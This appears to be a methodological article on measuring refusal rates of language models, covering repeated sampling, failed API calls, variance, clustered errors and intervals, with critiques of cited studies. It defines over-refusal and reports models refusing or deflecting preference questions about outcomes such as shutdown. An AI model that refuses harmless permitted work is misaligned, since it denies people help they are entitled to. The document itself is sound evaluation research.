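# Repeated sampling and failed calls in refusal-rate evaluations: how many responses per prompt, and what to divide by

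## What a refusal rate measures and how a call can end

A refusal-rate evaluation measures how often a language model declines to do what a prompt asks. The evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts to the model through a programming interface (API), sorts the responses into refusals and everything else, and reports the refusals as a percentage. A high percentage is usually good on harmful prompts, but it counts against the model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where refusing is called over-refusal. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which tested a safety filter in front of a small model, used both kinds, with 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones.

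The evaluator has to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt and how to handle calls that return no response. To make either decision sensibly, the evaluator first needs to know what the refusal rate estimates and how a call can end.

### Refusal as a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one call and a full answer on the next, even with the same settings.

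So each prompt has a refusal probability: the chance that a single response to it, under fixed settings, is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes this out for a prompt *x* and a set *S* of refusal texts:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

Here *P(y | x)* is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in *y*, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *S* has to be a list. The paper's list consists of stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able", so a refusal in any other words adds nothing to the sum. Many evaluators cannot see token probabilities, so they draw responses and count the refusals. The number of responses they schedule for each prompt is the repeat count, *K*.

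Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question *i* as *s<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>*, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the question's mean score and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is a random part that averages zero. If a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the prompt's refusal probability and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the random difference between a single response's score and that probability. The refusal rate over a set of prompts estimates the average of the *x<sub>i</sub>*.

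Models that behave differently can have the same average. Suppose one model refuses each prompt half the time, and another always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest. With one response per prompt, both have refusal rates near 50% and can't be told apart. With two responses per prompt, the first model gives mixed results on about half the prompts, while the second gives none.

Real models fall between these extremes. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, re-ran small models on a bias test that offers "unknown" as an answer, changing only the random seed. Fewer than 1% of the "unknown" answers turned into stereotyped answers on the second run for two of the models, compared with 27% for OLMo-2-1B.

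A prompt's refusal probability depends on the sampling settings. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so in principle each prompt's refusal probability was either 0 or 1 at that setting. Miller advises against making output less random just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour being studied.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chance of refusal given the prompt alone can differ from the chance given one particular chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated several independent chains for each prompt and then several outputs from each chain, up to 25 outputs per prompt. An ordinary evaluation sends the prompt and takes whatever chain the model produces, so it estimates the chance given the prompt alone.

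### From request to verdict

A script sends the prompt, which the provider's safety filter may inspect. The model generates text, which a filter may also inspect, and the result travels back over the network. Then a grader classifies it. The grader may be a person, a list of phrases or, very often, a second language model. The call can go wrong at any of these stages.

| Ending | What happens | What the log holds |
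| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | The response does what the prompt asks | Text |
| Partial compliance | The response delivers a recognisable part of the task | Text |
| Refusal | The model declines in its own words | Text |
| Provider block | The provider's safety filter stops the call | A status code or stop reason, sometimes with a fragment of text |
| Unusable output | The model returns gibberish, off-topic text, the wrong format or an empty string | Text without a codable answer, or no text |
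| Truncated output | The response hits the length limit | Incomplete text and a stop reason |
| Transport failure | A timeout, rate limit or server error prevents any response | An error |
| Unscored response | A response arrives, but the grader gives no usable verdict | Text without a verdict |

Partial compliance complicates comparisons between studies more than any other outcome. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They judged each response by whether it carried out the request, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, so the compliance rate is 17% or 21% depending on whether partial compliance counts. The same response can count as compliance in one study and as a refusal in another. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals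 in English and Somali, counts partial compliance as compliance, while *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, lists it among four refusal strategies.

Provider blocks are also awkward, because they do not all look alike. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three forms that a refusal can take on the company's API. The model may decline in ordinary text. A classifier may interrupt the response, ending the call with the stop reason "refusal", possibly after some text has arrived. Or the input may fail a validation check and produce an error with code 400. The classifier's interruption arrives with HTTP code 200, which marks a successful request, so a script that checks only whether calls succeeded will miss it.

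Li and colleagues, who saw API errors from safety filters in 2% of cases, describe such a block as in some ways the barest refusal possible. Counting it as a refusal is fair if the evaluation concerns the service as users experience it, but if it concerns the model's own behaviour, the block hides that behaviour. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* avoids having to choose by using four mutually exclusive outcomes: answered, refused by the model, blocked at input and blocked at output. This is better because readers can add separate counts together if they need to, but can't recover them from a combined total.

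Whether output is usable depends on the task. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked models for numerical ratings and accepted only responses that contained nothing but a number. That rule excludes both a polite refusal and a correct number with a sentence of commentary. Truncation overlaps with other endings because a response that reaches the length limit may already contain a clear refusal. Anthropic's *handling stop reasons* lists separate stop reasons for the length limit and for refusals.

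A response goes unscored when the grader fails. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge model's safety layer declined 34 of 800 prompt-and-response pairs, so the judge's calls ended with the stop reason "refusal", and people labelled those rows by hand. Dropping the rows would presumably have removed some of the most harmful material. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* is part of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Under this policy, the built-in extraction rules mark a response wrong if the model under test does not follow the required answer format, but a response stays unscored if the grading model produces an unreadable verdict.

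Even when every response gets a verdict, the measured rates can depend on the judge. In pilot data for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, two judge models agreed on whether a response was a refusal for 97.9% of 2,376 Gemini responses. They agreed much less on unsafe compliance, where swapping one judge for the other moved the rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. The study made refusal its primary outcome partly for this reason.

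### Null abstentions

After a transport failure there is no response to judge, but the data file still needs an entry for the scheduled call. A null abstention is a stored record that a scheduled call has no verdict because no response arrived. "Null" is the usual database term for a missing value, and "abstention" refers to the missing verdict rather than to anything the model was observed to do.

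Unlike a failed call, an answer of "I don't know" is a response and can receive a verdict. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and recorded whether models chose ABSTAIN or picked one of the remaining wrong options. It counted ABSTAIN as behaviour in its results and tallied calls that never completed separately. Rath likewise treats choosing "unknown" as an outcome in its own right.

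Failed calls and model responses are easy to mix up in code. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found refusals by searching for 14 phrases and also treated empty responses as non-answers. If a script stores a timeout as an empty string, a rule like that will count a network fault as model behaviour. By contrast, when all three requests of a run failed in transport, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) logged "no observed response" and excluded the run from every denominator.

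Nulls also let the evaluator measure how much of the planned evaluation took place. The number of scheduled calls, which the evaluator fixes before the run, is the number of prompts times *K*. Valid responses are the scheduled calls that ended in a verdict about the model or service under test, and coverage is valid responses divided by scheduled calls. For example, 100 prompts with five responses each make 500 scheduled calls. If 20 time out and the grader fails on five more, 475 valid responses remain and coverage is 95%. A prompt that lost two of its five calls effectively has a repeat count of three.

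### 11,528 calls to eight models

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, shows how much information a two-way split into refusals and answers would lose. Hung tested whether models' stated preferences hold when the question format changes. He presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats, with five repeats, for 11,528 calls in all. He classified every response before scoring, reasoning that a refusal is evidence about the question format and should not be dropped as a missing value.

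The percentages below exclude 128 calls from an open-ended interview, which had no answer to extract. That leaves 11,400 calls, or 1,425 per model. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Valid | Deflection | Hedge | Refusal | Malformed | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
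| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Hermes 3 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 37.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 5.8% |

"Valid" in Hung's table means an answer that the software could extract, which is narrower than the sense above, where a refusal is also a valid response. Claude refused 18.4% of all calls, or 22.5% of the calls it either answered or refused.

Hermes's refusal rate of 1.3% looks like that of a cooperative model, but it gave a usable answer to little more than a third of the calls. It hit the length limit on 32.4% of them, a figure Hung reports separately because a truncated response can still contain an answer. The main analysis needed a score in every cell of the design, so Hung had to drop Hermes, Claude and Llama, which had missing scores.

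Hung names the six categories but explains only truncation. A reader therefore cannot tell how a hedge differs from a deflection, which affects 3.6% of Claude's calls, or whether "error" covers anything besides transport failures.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

Claude's 18.4% is its refusal rate on the prompts Hung sent, and it may not hold for questions about its preferences in general. A different mix of prompt formats would have given different totals. Across the eight models, the format that asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes produced usable answers 71.9% of the time and refusals 8.6% of the time, while a format that described intensities in words produced usable answers 92.3% of the time.

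Statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader population of similar questions (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). The same distinction applies to refusal rates. Someone checking whether an update changed a model's behaviour on 200 standard prompts needs only the rate on those prompts, and enough repeats will estimate it precisely. A claim that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests is about a population, and more repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

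The population reading also rests on the often unstated assumption that the questions were drawn at random from what Miller describes as a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Adversarial prompts that a safety team wrote by hand were not drawn this way, and it can be hard to say what population they represent.

A percentage can also be an any-of-*K* rate, the share of prompts for which at least one of *K* responses shows the behaviour. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* used *K* = 2 in part of its pilot analysis, counting a prompt as positive if either of its first two responses was. This rate can differ greatly from an average. Of the two imaginary models that both refuse 50% of the time, the one that wavers on every prompt would comply at least once in five tries on about 97% of prompts, while the one with settled behaviour would do so on 50%. The any-of-*K*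 rate is useful to anyone worried about a user who simply asks again, but *K* should be reported with it, because the rate can rise but not fall as the evaluator draws more responses.

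## The statistics of repeating a prompt

An evaluator who sends *n* prompts and collects *K* responses to each has *nK* responses, and the refusal rate is the fraction that are refusals. This estimate has error from the choice of prompts and from the randomness of the responses. Repeats reduce only the second, so how much they help depends on the relative size of the two. Miller worked this out for model evaluations using standard sampling theory, and later papers build on his work.

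### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

Take one prompt with refusal probability *x<sub>i</sub>*, and score a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance of a single response's score, which is its average squared distance from *x<sub>i</sub>*, is *x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*). That comes to 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time and 0.0196 for one it refuses 98% of the time. The average of this quantity over prompts is the within-prompt variance, *W*. The refusal probabilities also differ from prompt to prompt, and their variance is the between-prompt variance, *V*:

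$$W = \mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)], \qquad V = \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

If responses to the same prompt are independent of each other, averaging *K* of them divides the within-prompt part by *K*. The share of refusals for a randomly chosen prompt then has variance *V* + *W*/*K*. Averaging over *n* independently chosen prompts divides the whole sum by *n*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{refusal rate}) = \frac{V + W/K}{n}$$

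The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. With enough prompts, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

The expected share of refusals among *K* responses to prompt *i* is *x<sub>i</sub>* for any *K*, so one response per prompt estimates the same refusal rate as twenty, only less precisely.

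Miller's example assumes that the *x<sub>i</sub>* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *V* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6, and the variance relative to a single response per prompt is (1 + 2/*K*)/3. Two responses cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't reduce *V*. Miller advises adding no more repeats once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *V*.

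An even spread favors repeats because it makes *W* twice as large as *V*. If a model almost always refuses most of the prompts and almost never refuses the rest, *V* is larger than *W*. The intraclass correlation, *V*/(*V* + *W*), expresses the relative size of *V* and *W* on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how alike two responses to the same prompt are, and it equals the share of single-response variance that repeats cannot remove. In Miller's example it is 1/3.

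### A refusal example

Suppose an evaluation has 200 prompts. The model refuses 80% of them with probability 0.98, another 10% with probability 0.5 and the last 10% with probability 0.02. The mean refusal probability is 83.6%, with *V* = 0.0945 and *W* = 0.0426, so the intraclass correlation is 0.69. The table gives standard errors in percentage points. The middle column gives the standard errors an evaluator would get by wrongly treating every response as an independent observation.

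| Responses per prompt | Rate over similar prompts | Same, wrongly treating responses as independent | Rate on these 200 prompts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

For a claim about similar prompts in general, collecting five responses per prompt instead of one makes the evaluation five times longer and reduces the standard error from 2.6 points to 2.3. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 2.2.

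The 1.2-point figure is the standard error the evaluator would get from 1,000 different prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so five of them carry less information than one response to each of five prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*K* − 1) × intraclass correlation, which is the factor by which assuming independence understates the variance. Here it is about 3.8, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as 266 independent ones.

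This mistake can make confidence intervals miss the true rate much more often than they should. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models repeatedly on 99 programming problems, then simulated datasets that resembled three of those models. Nominal 95% intervals calculated by pooling all the runs contained the true rate for the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

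### When only these prompts matter

The last column of the table applies to an evaluator who cares only about these 200 prompts. A rerun would use the same prompts, so the spread between them adds no error. The variance therefore has no *V* term and is *W*/(*nK*).

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which half the per-prompt probabilities are 0 and the other half are 1. Such a model scores exactly 50% on every run. With 200 prompts, the usual formula would still give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is right for a claim about new prompts but doesn't apply to the score on these 200.

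Researchers disagree about how often this narrower reading is appropriate. Ye considers it appropriate for comparing two models on the same published benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would use it only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions, because most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability. That seems too strict for a regression test, which only checks whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a standard list of prompts.

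Pooling all the responses is also wrong under this reading, but here it overstates the uncertainty, giving 1.2 points in the example where 0.65 is correct. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their real data. Their pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

### Lowering the temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), *W* falls to roughly zero and repeats look unnecessary. In a section headed "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce *W*.

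His argument uses a true/false test that the model answers with a single token. At the normal temperature, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. *W* falls to 0, but *V* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. *V* + *W* was already 1/4, so the variance with one response per prompt is unchanged, but repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their mean is 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at temperature 0.

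For refusals, the shift in the average is the more serious problem. A prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time would become one it always refuses, and the 2% of responses that comply would be missing from the data.

Measurements support the warning, although they come from tasks other than refusal. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two answers, with the instructions reworded in 48 ways. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, one Qwen model became almost perfectly repeatable, but its dependence on the wording rose nearly fivefold. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at both settings, and only the shares due to questions and to responses changed.

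If users will run the model at temperature 0, the evaluator should test it at that setting. Otherwise, Miller suggests repeating the prompt or, where the answer is a single token, reading the token probabilities directly. Reading the probabilities removes *W* without changing the model's behaviour. However, refusals rarely fit in a single token, and a list of stock phrases like the one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives only an approximation.

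### How many repeats are worth paying for

If new prompts are free, it is best to sample each prompt only once. With a fixed total of *T* = *nK* calls, the variance is (*KV* + *W*)/*T*, which grows with *K*. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. In the refusal example, 1,000 calls give a standard error of 1.2 points when spread over 1,000 prompts and 2.3 points when spread over 200.

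But new prompts do cost something. Someone has to write each one, check that it is really harmful or really harmless, and perhaps remove near-duplicates. Let *c<sub>p</sub>* be the cost of adding a prompt and *c<sub>r</sub>* the cost of a call, including grading. A budget *B* then buys *n* = *B*/(*c<sub>p</sub>* + *Kc<sub>r</sub>*) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{(V + W/K)(c_p + Kc_r)}{B} = \frac{Vc_p + Wc_r + KVc_r + Wc_p/K}{B}$$

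Only the last two terms in the numerator depend on *K*. One grows with *K* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p\,W}{c_r\,V}}$$

Zhou and colleagues give this formula for code benchmarks. In the refusal example, if a new prompt costs as much as 20 calls, *K*\* is the square root of 20 × 0.0426/0.0945, or about 3.

Precision suffers little when the number of responses per prompt is somewhat above or below the optimum. A budget equal to the price of 5,000 calls pays for 238 prompts with one response each, 217 with three, 200 with five or 166 with ten. The standard errors are 2.40, 2.24, 2.27 and about 2.44 points, so using five responses instead of three adds only 0.03 points. At a fixed budget, a second response per prompt improves precision in this example only if a new prompt costs more than about 4.4 calls.

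Human grading lowers the optimal number of responses per prompt because it makes each call more expensive. The formula assumes that the evaluator can get more prompts and wants to generalise beyond them. If the evaluator is interested only in a fixed list of prompts, each repeat reduces the variance *W*/(*nK*), and the only limit is how much precision the evaluator is willing to pay for.

The money could also go towards testing different wordings of the same request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Shifting calls towards more questions and more prompt wordings roughly halved the error. At the two smallest budgets, nominal 95% intervals that did not account for wording contained the true value only 91% and 93% of the time.

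### Estimating V and W from the data

Nobody knows *V* and *W* in advance, but an evaluator can estimate both from a pilot with at least two responses per prompt. Write *p̂<sub>i</sub>* for the share of responses to prompt *i* that were refusals. The estimators that Zhou and colleagues use are

$$\hat W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \hat V = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat W}{K}$$

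where *s*²(*p̂*) is the ordinary sample variance of the prompts' refusal shares. The factor *K*/(*K* − 1) is there because a handful of responses lie closer to their own average than to the true probability, so their raw spread is too small. With two responses per prompt the estimate of *W* is simply half the share of prompts with mixed results. In the refusal example about 17 of the 200 prompts would have one refusal and one other response, and half of 17/200 is 0.0425.

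The subtraction in the second formula removes response noise that would otherwise be counted as differences between prompts. Feng and colleagues' uncorrected estimate for their Qwen model was the same before and after the temperature change, because the fall in response noise offset the growing effect of the wording. For a standard error, however, the evaluator should not subtract anything, because the error of the refusal rate depends on *V* + *W*/*K*, which is what *s*²(*p̂*) estimates.

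With few prompts or few repeats, the estimate of *V* can come out negative, although this never happened in the full results of Zhou and colleagues. They found that two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. This prediction is rough but good enough to choose between two repeats and ten. They conclude that, on their benchmark, repeats are mainly useful for estimating *V* and *W*, because they improve precision only slightly.

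Evaluators sometimes run the whole evaluation several times and report the standard deviation of the overall rates. This standard deviation reflects only the variation within prompts. In the refusal example it would be about 1.5 points, while the standard error of a single run for similar prompts is 2.6 points. It is also a very noisy estimate of the within-prompt variation. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the spread of the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level results.

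### Standard errors that respect the prompt

The simplest correct method is to average the responses to each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the *n* prompt averages. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, does this with several runs per task and uses the *t* distribution, which gives slightly wider intervals when there are few tasks.

Clustered standard errors get to the same place from the individual responses. Let *N* be the total number of responses, *s<sub>j,c</sub>* the score of response *j* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* the overall average. Miller's formula is

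$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}(s_{j,c}-\bar s)(s_{k,c}-\bar s)}$$

where SE is the standard error under independence. The triple sum multiplies the deviations of every pair of responses in the same cluster. If the responses in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When each prompt is a cluster and every prompt has *K* responses, the result is almost identical to the one from prompt averages.

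Resampling by prompt, a form of bootstrap, avoids the formula. The evaluator draws *n* prompts at random from the original list, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a prompt is drawn, all its responses are included. The evaluator calculates the refusal rate, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

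Zhou and colleagues also redrew the responses within each selected prompt. This counts part of the response noise twice, because the observed shares already include it, but the effect was small. In their simulations with 99 problems, intervals computed with this extra step contained the true rate 94.9% to 95.6% of the time, and intervals computed without it did so 93.5% to 94.8% of the time.

Safety evaluations often wrap one harmful request in several jailbreak templates or translate it into several languages. The resulting prompts are not independent, so the cluster should be the original request. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals. It averages ten trials for each of the 600 requests, then clusters those averages by original request. On benchmarks with grouped questions, Miller found that clustering made the standard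 error between 1.1 and 3 times as large.

Confidence intervals that account for clustering need a reasonable number of clusters to be reliable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. When all the tasks in a coding-benchmark sample came from one repository, resampling whole repositories never worked, because there was only one to draw from.

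Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated designs. An evaluator with 500 prompts built from eight harmful requests has much the same problem, and only adding more requests will help much, not more repeats or templates.

### Comparing two models

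Two models that answer the same prompts share the luck of the draw. If the list happens to contain many borderline requests, both refusal rates will probably move in the same direction and the difference between them will move less. To make use of this, the evaluator subtracts one model's refusal share from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error from the *n* differences. With *K* responses per prompt from each model, the variance of the average difference is

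$$\frac{V_A + V_B - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B) + (W_A + W_B)/K}{n}$$

The covariance term is large when the two models tend to refuse the same prompts. Suppose an update to the model in the refusal example leaves *V* and *W* unchanged, and the old and new refusal probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. With five responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 1.3 points if the evaluator accounts for it.

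Repeats matter much more in a paired comparison than for a single rate. Pairing cancels most of *V* but none of *W*, so response noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. With one response per prompt, the paired standard error would be 2.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 6.4 points with one response per prompt and 3.8 with five.

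Miller gives a similar planning example with 198 questions, in which going from one to ten responses per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the paired differences, where his assumptions imply 1/12. With the correct variance, the smallest detectable difference still falls, from about 12.9 to about 6.8 points.

In a large collection of benchmark results, Wang found that response noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons. But those benchmarks all score correctness, and models with different safety training may differ more in which prompts they refuse than models of similar ability differ in which problems they find hard. In that case, pairing would cancel less of *V* and repeats would help less.

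### Rates near 0% or 100%, and small sets of prompts

Everything so far relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow an approximately normal distribution. This approximation is less accurate for rates near 0% or 100%, and good models often refuse close to 100% of harmful prompts and close to 0% of harmless ones. If a model refuses all 50 prompts in a set, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it refuses 48 of the 50, the upper end of the interval is above 100%.

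Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with 3 to 100 questions to see how often different confidence intervals contained the true rate. Intervals based on the normal approximation contained it too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrapping also did poorly on small sets. If all 50 responses are refusals, every resample is also 50 refusals, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

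Two simple alternatives worked well, and both take a few lines of code. The Wilson interval contains every true rate statistically compatible with the observed count. The Bayesian interval comes from treating every rate as equally likely at first, then updating to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + refusals and 1 + non-refusals. For 50 refusals out of 50, the lower end of both intervals is about 93%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the better-known Clopper–Pearson "exact" interval because it tends to be wider than necessary.

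These intervals are designed for one yes-or-no result per prompt. With repeats, an evaluator can treat each prompt's *K* responses as a group and use a model that Bowyer and colleagues tested for grouped questions. It assumes that each group has its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and estimates the overall rate and the spread together. In their simulations of grouped questions, this was the only method that worked across all sample sizes, and both ordinary and clustered normal intervals were unreliable on small sets. The test somewhat favoured this method because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. When they changed the assumed distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. For paired comparisons on small sets, they also recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the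 pairing.

When a model refuses all 50 prompts five times each, the evaluator can choose an interval without modelling. For a claim about similar prompts, the cautious choice is to count 50 observations, because the five responses to each prompt may be near-copies of one another and, with no variation in the data, the intraclass correlation can't be estimated. The lower end of the Wilson interval is then 92.9%. For a claim about these 50 prompts alone, the evaluator can pool all 250 responses, which raises the lower end to 98.5%. Pooling is safe for that purpose. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, pooled Wilson intervals contained the fixed-set rate at least 99.6% of the time, while the normal interval based on *W* did so only 91.3% of the time for the model whose results varied least between runs.

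## Experiments that send the same prompt many times

How much repeating a prompt helps depends on how often the model changes its decision on that prompt, which has to be measured. The most direct measurement for refusals is in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 harmful prompts.

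### Twenty responses to each prompt

Larsen sent every prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature. This gave 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The main judge was Llama 3.1 70B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku served as a second judge for the newer models.

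Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. The share of unstable prompts rose with temperature, from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1.0. Labels also varied more on prompts that models complied with more often. This is partly arithmetic, because a prompt that a model always refuses has no variation, so any compliance makes it less stable.

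The 18% to 28% figure includes prompts for which 19 of the 20 labels agree, so it depends heavily on the number of responses per prompt. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.98 has a 33% chance of a mixed result in 20 responses but only a 4% chance in two. Larsen also scored each prompt on a stability index and called the prompt unstable if its score fell below 0.8. By that stricter test, 6.7% of prompts were unstable for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5, with the other two models in between.

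Larsen then measured how well a few responses predict the majority label of all 20. A single response matched that label 92.4% of the time, three responses 95.0%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. Larsen concluded that benchmarks need at least three responses per prompt and that deployment decisions need ten or more.

Later revisions changed several details. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, according to the first version, but from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, according to a later one. The mean stability index at temperature 0 is 0.951 in the original text and 0.977 in the revised abstract. The agreement figures barely changed (92.5% for one response), but the revision clarifies that they are for Llama 3.1 8B alone. The recommendation in the revised abstract changed to one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher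 ones and ten when pooling temperatures, but the recommendation in the conclusion is still at least three.

### Are three responses enough?

The agreement figures are too high because Larsen drew the small samples from the same 20 responses that define the right answer. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, the prompt has no true majority label, and a single response will match the majority of 20 fresh responses half the time. But if that response is one of the 20, it helps decide the majority and will match it 59% of the time. The majority of ten responses drawn from the 20 will match about 73% of the time.

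The previous section's refusal example, in which a tenth of the prompts are 50–50 and the rest are nearly settled, shows how much this can matter. The table compares Larsen's results with the agreement an evaluator would see in that example if ties were broken at random.

| Responses drawn | Larsen's result | Example, compared with the 20 they came from | Example, compared with 20 fresh responses |
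| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 95.0% |

In the example, nearly all of the gain from three responses to ten comes from the overlap. Larsen's real prompts surely include some that usually, but not always, get the same outcome, and for those prompts, ten responses identify the majority better than three. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gain comes from this improvement and how much from the overlap.

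Three responses may also be too few to reach the 95% threshold. Larsen's confidence interval for three responses runs from 93.8% to 96.2%, and five is the smallest number tested for which the whole interval lies above 95%.

Pooling the temperatures causes a different problem, because an evaluator normally runs a model at one setting and Larsen's majority label combines four. According to the revised abstract, a single response agreed with the reference label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, where three responses reached about 95%. An intermediate revision gave a range of 94.2% to 97.7% at fixed temperatures, so these figures are not settled. With five seeds per temperature, each response also has more influence on the majority label it is compared with, so a single response to a 50–50 prompt would match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time.

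To measure a refusal rate, the evaluator should average the responses instead of taking a majority vote on each prompt. A model that complied with every prompt 30% of the time would have a refusal rate of 70%, but majority voting over enough responses would label every prompt a refusal, for a reported rate of 100%. Collecting more responses would make that wrong result more consistent.

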